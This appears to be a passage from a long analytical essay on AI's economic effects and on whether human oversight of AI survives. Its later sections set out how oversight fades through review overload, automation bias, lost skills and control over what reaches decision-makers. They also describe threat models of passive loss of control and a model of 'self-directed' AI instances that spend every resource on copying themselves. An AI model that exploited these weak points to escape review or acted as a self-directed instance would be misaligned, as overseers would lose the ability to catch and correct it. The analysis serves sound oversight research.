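Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do after the AI has written the code, such as reviewing it and deciding when it is ready.

These figures also roughly measure how much developers rely on AI. If they went back to their old pace without AI, they would make 64% fewer commits (1.8 ÷ 2.8) but only 23% fewer releases (0.3 ÷ 1.3). They therefore look very dependent on AI for commits but only moderately dependent on it for releases.

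The size of the bottleneck depends on how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next stage. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra AI is useless without extra human work, as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is low. For a single stage, with AI and people given equal weight for simplicity, their kind of equation becomes:

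output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work that arrives from AI, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, but raising A without limit raises output by only 26%, because people can't review any faster. Dismissing the people reduces both H and output to zero, which is a 100% loss by the removal test.

That last result follows from the form of the equation, which gives zero for any elasticity below 1, and wasn't tested by removing the developers. The equation also assumes that the second input must be human. If AI learned to review code and prepare releases as well as people do, both inputs could grow together and the limit would disappear. Slow growth in releases is therefore evidence that people still matter at the later stages, but not of how long they will.

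The number of new apps in four large app stores grew, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't. A larger share of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may have been worse, or people may need time to find them. The study had only indirect measures of quality, and it left out the software that companies write for themselves, where some of the missing gains could be.

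Generative AI has advanced furthest in software. If human bottlenecks still limit output there, they probably also limit it in most other industries, where firms have had less time to reorganise their work.

### What has happened to jobs?

Radiology shows why it is risky to predict employment from what AI can do. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan notes in the World Bank slides that nobody seems to have identified an ability that explains this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. For example, a radiologist also takes responsibility for a diagnosis, and patients may continue to want a person to do so and the law may continue to require it.

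Broad employment figures have shown little sign of replacement either. In the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list the evidence that persuaded Thompson about jobs: economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. *AI as Normal Technology* does mention substantial job losses in a few occupations, though, such as copywriting and translation.

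Figures like these could miss the start of replacement. If a firm keeps its analysts but stops recruiting new ones, counting the people who still have jobs would understate the change, as counting horses did. Displaced workers can also move to lower-paid jobs, as some telephone operators did, without raising the unemployment rate.

A stronger test would be whether hiring has fallen most in the occupations where AI now does the most work, and whether employers of those workers have kept up their output with fewer people.

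## How long do people add anything to a human–AI team?

In chess, people could still improve a computer's play for ten to twenty years after computers overtook them. In several recent tests of medical diagnosis, doctors added nothing measurable to what AI achieved alone. In other fields, how long people remain on the team depends on why they are still involved.

People can stay necessary because AI can't do some step of the work, because a person does it more cheaply, or because customers want or the law requires a person. Gaps in ability close as AI improves, and a person's cost advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper. But a legal requirement, such as a rule that only a human judge may pass sentence, remains until someone changes the law, however good the software gets. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, doesn't yet include such laws, although they could slow automation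 in jobs such as lawyer and judge.

Customers may stop preferring humans sooner. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". The example is persuasive where the result is easy to see, such as a cure, but less so for a court, because defendants may care about who has the right to sentence them as well as whether the sentence is correct.

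### When AI speeds up 90% of the work

Suppose AI can speed up a share s of a job and makes that share k times faster, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole job then becomes faster by this factor:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about parallel computers in 1967. Suppose a job used to take 100 hours, and AI now does 90% of it (s = 0.9) 100 times as fast (k = 100). People still need 10 hours for their tenth, and the AI needs 0.9 hours for the rest. The job now takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9.2 times as fast, and people's work takes up 92% of that time.

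| AI's speed on its 90% of the work | Speed of the whole job | People's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 99% |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100% |

This makes people more valuable at the tenth of the job they still do. Without the AI, doing that tenth twice as fast would save 5 hours out of 100. With the AI, the same speedup cuts the job from 10.9 hours to 5.9. Doubling the AI's speed instead would save less than half an hour.

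It also gives the firm a much stronger reason to remove them. If AI could do the last tenth as fast as it does the rest, the job would take one hour instead of 10.9. A firm might accept AI that did this part noticeably worse than a person, especially if its mistakes harmed others rather than the firm.

Being indispensable as a group doesn't keep all the staff employed either. Each job now needs a tenth as much human work, so if customers wanted only twice as many jobs done, a fifth of the staff could do all the human work. The firm would still stop without that fifth, but the other four-fifths would have nothing to do.

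The formula's main weakness as a forecast is that it holds the human share fixed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work will be the last bottleneck, and that even 1% of essential human oversight would hold back explosive growth. But with a 1% human share (s = 0.99), the formula still allows up to a hundredfold speed-up, and an economy could change radically before reaching that limit.

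Firms may also stop using people for steps that people still do better, if AI does the steps on either side. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that when work is a sequence of dependent steps, the cheapest arrangement can be to let AI do an unbroken run of them, including some at which people have the advantage. Suppose a step takes a person five minutes and AI eight, and AI does the steps before and after it. If each handover between the person and the AI takes four minutes of explaining and checking, using the person takes 13 minutes in total, while using AI takes eight. Existing patterns of automation fit the theory, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

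### Weak links across an economy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to whole economies. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so improving the strong links does little. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up dramatically only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases its title's conclusion on this argument, though Jones expects AI itself to keep improving very quickly.

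How quickly machines take over the weak links depends on how fast they are catching up with people at each task. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates from American data that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At a difference of 3 points, a machine that is an eighth as productive as a person would take about 70 years to catch up. At 30 points, it would take about eight years.

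Much of the dispute over the model is about which of these rates to expect. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), one of the model's simulations has output only about 4% higher by 2040. In its fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30% by then, because it predicts that automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. A competing model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Past rates favour Jones and Tonetti, but those rates come from machines that couldn't learn new tasks the way current AI can.

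Risk could be high even if growth is slow. Jones points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. For example, someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### If AI could do every task

Restrepo assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and asks what work people would do as computing power kept growing. His model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price soars if it doesn't. Likely examples are producing food and energy, science, policing and decision-making. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and, more surprisingly, the work of courts.

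In the model, AI eventually works on every bottleneck task, although people may do some of the work too. Suppose only people did one of these tasks. Its supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy. At some point, using computers for it would be worth almost any price. This is why AI would not leave people the bottleneck task they are least bad at, even though the theory of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade when one is better at everything.

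People would still earn wages, because their work would save computing power that could do something else. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes $30 of computing, an employer has no reason to pay more than $30 for that hour. Wages would therefore level off while the economy kept growing, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn no less than before AI if labour and computing power were the only scarce resources. Individual workers could still lose, and competition for land or energy could leave workers as a group worse off.

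How AI takes over people's tasks depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, AI takes them over gradually, as each becomes worth the computing power it needs. If computing power is plentiful but AI can't yet do certain tasks, the people who do those tasks earn a premium, which disappears as soon as AI can do them all. In the Amdahl's law example, people who are highly paid for the tenth of the work that AI can't do would lose their premium this way.

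Scarce computing power could keep people employed for a while. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers, based on early 2023 figures. Eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the computers' capacity. If computing power doubled every year, computers would need about 16 to 23 years to catch up. But AI already does many tasks with far less computing power than a brain, and people would lose their cost advantage in those tasks much sooner.

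Restrepo ends by applying a version of the removal test to the whole economy. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his model "we would not be missed". The bottleneck work that AI takes over also includes policing and national security, so most jobs left to people would give them little leverage, as in Borretti's full-employment scenario.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model. If computers cannot do some essential physical task, people remain necessary however much computing power there is. This goes further than Timothy B. Lee's forecast, which implies that physical work would delay Restrepo's result by decades but probably not prevent it.

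### Chess, 1997 to the present

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The following year, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. In June 1998 he drew 3–3 in this format with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. The computers apparently removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

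In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov later wrote in the *New York Review of Books* that a good method of working with the machine had mattered more than strong players or strong hardware. Many people took this as a model for the future of work.

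The advantage didn't last. Human–engine teams were still winning freestyle events in the early 2010s, but in 2017 engines playing alone finished ahead of the best of these teams at one event. That December, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself and had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. By 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, the human in such a team is "pure deadweight". Almost all games in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines, are now draws.

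The mixed period in chess lasted about twenty years if it began with Deep Blue's victory. But world champions could still draw matches against leading programs in 2002 and 2003. If the period began in 2006, when a reigning champion last lost such a match, it lasted about eleven years.

The period in which people add something could be much shorter in AI research than in chess. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that the field could reach parity within about four years and supremacy, the point at which people become a hindrance, within another year. By then, the equivalent of millions of AI researchers would be working to improve AI, whereas better chess engines didn't speed up the development of their successors. But people are unusually easy to do without in chess, because its rules don't change, every game has a clear result, and nothing has to happen outside the computer. Few institutions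 are like that, and it's uncertain whether AI research is.

### Do people with AI do better than AI alone?

Researchers have to test the AI by itself to find out whether people add anything to a human–AI team, because comparing the team with people working alone only shows whether the AI helps.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) collected 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI systems are now obsolete. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The result depended on whether people or AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, AI 73% and both together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored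 55%, AI 73% and both together 69%. When people were worse than the AI at a task, they apparently also struggled to tell when it was right.

Several newer medical experiments had results more like those for the hotel reviews than those for the birds. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources, but this barely improved their scores. The model alone scored far higher than either group. The doctors may have ignored good advice, or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

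A better way of working together helps. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians did somewhat better when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own than when they saw it afterwards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Neither group of clinicians working with the AI performed significantly differently from the AI alone.

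*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* also found almost no difference between AI alone and doctors with AI. It covered only five cases, and it describes the doctors' gain from AI as a "116.1% quality improvement", although their score rose by 16%.

| Experiment | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above people alone |
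| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 85% (AI first) or 82% (clinician first) | 90% |
| *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* | 28.97 points | 33.62 points | 33.80 points |

The form of the advice may matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors who saw a model's standard answer scored 5 percentage points higher than doctors without AI, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Either difference could be due to chance. Human–AI teams may therefore have room to improve, but as AI gets better, they also have to score higher to outperform AI alone.

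On these tasks, removing the doctors would reduce performance little, if at all. But the tasks start from a written case, after someone has already done much of the human work by examining the patient, noticing which symptoms mattered and recording them. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports on a study published in *Science* in April 2026, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on tasks that included real emergency cases. There too, other staff had already seen the patients.

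### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft tried to include more of the diagnostic process in its tests of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the possible diagnoses, for example, while another looks for reasons to doubt the leading one. For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis.

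A second language model has the full case and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If they order a test that the original doctors never did, the model makes up a plausible result, since a missing result would suggest that the test was irrelevant. A third model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of at least four counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

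In the version published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Doctors got 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online references. Journals publish such cases because they are puzzling, so the cases are harder than most in everyday medicine. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80% right and doctors got 47%, a smaller but still large gap.

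This is strong evidence that AI can choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, choices that the written cases had already made for it. It is weaker evidence about whole hospitals, because Microsoft compared the system with individual doctors rather than teams of specialists. The comparison also left out tasks such as calming a frightened patient or taking a blood sample. EconoTimes reported no results for doctors working with the system. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

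### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of a human–AI team in medicine had a much better result for people. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this standard procedure or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one radiologist or two should read each scan.

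Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. In the AI group, 1.55 per 1,000 women had a cancer appear between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. That 12% reduction could be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. But the goal of the trial was to show that AI wasn't more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that goal.

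*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&Health, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. If this figure counts readings, about 88% of the scans in the AI group had only one human reader. The AI had taken over most of the second radiologist's job, and the results improved.

The trial had no group whose scans were read by AI alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist still caught cancers the AI would have missed or was there mainly to take responsibility for the decision.

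## Does human oversight survive inside a mixed system?

Someone who signs off an AI system's work is a check on it only if they can tell when the work is wrong and can correct or stop it. Some threat models, including *AI 2027*, assume that this oversight fades away. A House of Lords Library briefing describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising appropriate oversight. Laws, by contrast, usually assume that a person in the process will keep judging and intervening. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on.

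A long mixed period would test both assumptions, because human overseers would stay in their jobs for decades. They could keep all their formal power and still lose effective power if they had too much to review, deferred to the AI, lost the skill to judge its work, or saw only what someone else had selected for them.

Governments already face this problem. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. They classed 445 of these uses as high-impact, meaning the AI can shape decisions with legal or material consequences for a citizen.

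### Too much to check

Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 difficult decisions a year, and its reviewers spend an hour checking each one. AI then doubles the number of decisions every year, but the reviewers still have only 1,000 hours.

| Year | Decisions | Time for each if reviewers check them all | Share that can get a full hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 60 minutes | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 30 minutes | 50% |
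| 2 | 4,000 | 15 minutes | 25% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 7.5 minutes | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 3.5 seconds | 0.1% |

If an office's output doubles every year and its reviewing capacity stays the same, only one decision in eight can get the original scrutiny after three years. Hiring more reviewers only slows this decline unless capacity grows as fast as output. If output grows by a factor of g each year and reviewing capacity by a factor of c, the share of decisions that can get full scrutiny after t years is (c/g)ᵗ. With capacity growing 50% a year, the office could fully check only 42% of its decisions after three years and 6% after ten.

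How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that in the third year the AI makes the same mistake in 80 of the 8,000 decisions, and the reviewers fully check 1,000 at random. If they recognise the mistake in any case they check, the chance that they miss all 80 is less than one in 40,000. But if there is a single disastrous decision, they have a seven in eight chance of missing it. They can improve their chance of catching it by checking the cases that look risky, as long as the disastrous one does look risky.

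### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (submitted code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

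The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

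On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People also commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests. They did more real checking in total, but it covered a smaller share of the work.

Quality didn't noticeably suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers didn't follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. This is good evidence against the idea that quality drops sharply as soon as people review less of the code. The automated reviewers may have caught the bugs, or many of the old human reviews may have added little.

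The study is much weaker evidence that human oversight has become unnecessary. A company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The study covers less than a year after the target was set, at a company that did not limit its spending on AI tools. Code is also easier to undo than many government decisions.

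Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar thinning of review in public code from 224 organisations. With accounts that submit changes in bulk excluded, people still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024, but by June 2026 they wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the comment rate was 36% of the early 2024 rate. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, though cleaner or wordier code would also get fewer comments per line.

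### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Recent experiments disagree about how common it is.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers, first alone and then with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the sources cited by the model supported its answer. They resisted incorrect advice 92% of the time when they saw no supporting source, but only 35% of the time when they thought a source supported it. They accepted correct advice 34% of the time when they saw no supporting source and 77% of the time when they thought there was one. The sources may not fully explain these differences, because a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been readier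 to think that its source supported it.

In a trial of AI for diagnosing lung tissue samples, AI advice rarely made pathologists less accurate, largely because the AI was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. The AI was wrong in 120 observations, and in 12 of those, or one in ten, the pathologist adopted its mistake and did worse as a result.

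People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the West Point military academy with members of the public on an identification task. One group switched to incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention, another common form of automation bias.

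Results from real clinics are harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

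Studies disagree about automation bias, perhaps partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

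But expertise isn't complete protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
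|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so the table overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt them. It still shows that even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong.

Deferring to AI can be sensible. In several of the diagnostic tests described earlier, AI alone did at least as well as doctors working with it, so a doctor who often overruled it might harm patients. But overseers are there to catch the AI's mistakes, and if those become very rare, an overseer who approves everything will look almost as good as one who checks carefully. An employer who judged overseers by their average accuracy could reward the one who approves everything.

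### Losing the skill to check

Experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study resist bad advice, and people usually get experience by doing the work. If AI does most of that work, future overseers may never become as good at spotting mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation could make systems harder to oversee, partly because operators' skills would decline.

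Some evidence suggests that this happens when people learn new skills with AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI left developers with a weaker understanding of the concepts and made them worse at reading and debugging code, and on average it didn't save them a significant amount of time. These experiments can't show how a profession would change over thirty years.

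An office could lose its experience of working without AI too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose careers last 40 years and the office hires at a steady rate. Ten years after AI arrives, three-quarters of the staff will still remember working without it. After 20 years, half will, and after 40 years nobody will. Tests of oversight in the first decade would therefore mostly measure people who had learned the job without AI.

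Human oversight may already be weakening among AI researchers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI has written that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code any more.

Institutions can deliberately preserve skills. Regulators already examine nuclear plant operators and pilots on what they understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose what they call a comprehension audit, a similar check for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software and ask the people responsible to explain it without using AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

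This would test understanding directly rather than inferring it from the number of reviews. It would take time, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for leading AI companies that makes such understanding a condition of continuing development.

### Who decides what reaches the decision-maker?

An overseer with plenty of time and skill could still lose influence over decisions if they see only part of the evidence. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the term "procedural drift" for small changes in what information reaches a decision-maker, how others prepare the options, and what counts as good performance. Together, these changes can shift control to whoever prepares the information and options, while the decision-maker continues to sign off on the decisions.

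Niu takes the idea from imperial China. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors needed to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they turned to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers but gained the authority to prioritize some reports and delay others. Without falsifying anything, they could then influence which problems the emperor treated as urgent.

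In 1380, the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister so that he could hold all executive power himself. But the paperwork that had made the post powerful remained, and no emperor could answer it all alone, so secretaries began to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject any of these drafts, but according to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

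AI can do both the eunuchs' job and the secretaries'. A system that searches a government's records chooses the few documents that an official will read, and the official usually can't see what it left out. A system that drafts decisions makes it much easier to approve than to refuse. Suppose an official has eight hours to decide 40 files. Approving a draft takes two minutes, but rejecting one takes an hour because the official has to read the original records and write a new decision. The official can reject at most six drafts, even if 20 are wrong.

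The official may also approve the AI's recommendation to avoid blame. Officials who overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong are blamed for ignoring it, but they can blame the system if they follow it and it is wrong.

Niu gives two modern examples. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims, and treated traits such as dual nationality as signs of risk. Officials could in theory review individual files, but in practice a high-risk label amounted to a presumption of guilt. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme automatically demanded money from welfare recipients, who then had to prove they didn't owe it.

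Both cases show that human review can fail inside a modern state, but neither shows that AI alone was responsible. The Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law, also blamed rigid enforcement and weak legal safeguards in the Dutch case. Similar uses of AI are common elsewhere. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty cases and found that state governments often use AI both to help people and to control who gets welfare or health services.

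Niu also looked for a wider pattern in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. As a country put more of its public services online, a public database became less likely to record any AI failures there in the following year. This could mean that digital governments hide their failures, or that they have fewer of them. Niu accepts that the data can't show which, and the clearest result comes from only six countries, so the statistics add little to the individual cases.

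### What the rules ask for

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act addresses some of these problems by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can make exceptions for policing and border control.

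These requirements don't take effect until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the EU has made mostly cosmetic changes and given itself more time.

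Even when the rules apply, they may not address the causes of weak oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law places too much responsibility on AI providers, and so deals poorly with the conditions in which people use their systems. A provider could warn an official about automation bias, but the official's employer could still assign 200 files a day, because Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Compliance is also hard to test, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. An inspector can more easily check whether a stop button works than whether the person overseeing the system would know when to press it.

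On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

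The last two would be particularly useful because they don't rely on the overseer to notice everything. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of much more capable systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

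### Can several overseers catch what one misses?

Besides having people check individual systems, real institutions answer to auditors, courts, journalists and competitors, and layered coexistence would leave many of these outside checks in place. Suppose three separate bodies check a decision, and each misses 20% of serious mistakes. If they miss mistakes independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% will get past all three, which can be much better than the result of a single good check.

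There is evidence that outsiders can notice problems that insiders miss. Niu cites a widely used American algorithm that used predicted healthcare costs to estimate how ill patients were. It gave too low a priority to Black patients who were sicker than their costs suggested, and this went largely unnoticed until outside researchers examined the algorithm.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that a loss of accountability isn't inevitable, because it results from how people design institutions and AI systems. They want named humans to remain responsible for decisions, and staff to be able to verify that the AI is working properly. Administrative courts and freedom of information laws add checks from outside. AI could make a bureaucracy easier to oversee if it kept complete, searchable records of how officials reached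 their decisions.

Schmitz and Bryson also consider moral differences between officials a safeguard. People with different moral views notice different problems, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. An office that relied on one AI system could lose this variety even if it kept some of its staff.

The same problem could affect separate institutions. In the example above, suppose all three bodies use the same AI to summarise the evidence, and its summaries hide 10% of serious mistakes. Each body still misses 20% overall, and an organisation chart would still show three layers of oversight, but the share of serious mistakes that all three miss rises from 0.8% to about 10%.

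Niu's proposed remedies would help. Systems would record which documents they had left out, and important decisions would come with a written case against them. Officials would have to give reasons before approving a draft, and evaluators independent of the developers could block a release. These measures slow work down, and Niu doubts that private companies under competitive pressure would adopt them without regulation. Rival firms may expose each other's mistakes, but they may also copy each other's cuts to human review.

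Outside checks can also be slow. A parliamentary inquiry in the Netherlands and a Royal Commission in Australia investigated the two benefits scandals, but only after a great deal of harm had been done. Governments can repay money they wrongly took, but a late inquiry would help much less after an irreversible decision.

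## Does AI's dependence on people keep people safe?

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they would depend on people as people depend on animals. But people depend on chickens and pigs for food, and industrial-scale mistreatment of farm animals is still legal and common, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Dependence can also end, as it did when American farmers got tractors and stopped keeping horses for work.

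Butler's idea matters more if human oversight is weak. People who can no longer catch an AI system's mistakes might still be safe if the system couldn't keep running without them. Lo and Zhao (2026) tested this with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They found that needing people can make AI more helpful, but only if people mainly support the AI systems that have helped them, and even then the arrangement can cause its own breakdown.

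### Why AI might evolve to help people

Lo and Zhao treat AI as an evolving population. The basic unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Instances of the same model family form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts roughly three months to a year. Instances bring in money and attention, which make more instances possible in the next cycle.

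In each cycle, an instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance uses some of its resources to provide a service for people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more copies. "Aligned" describes only what an instance does, so the model requires no assumptions about the instance's goals.

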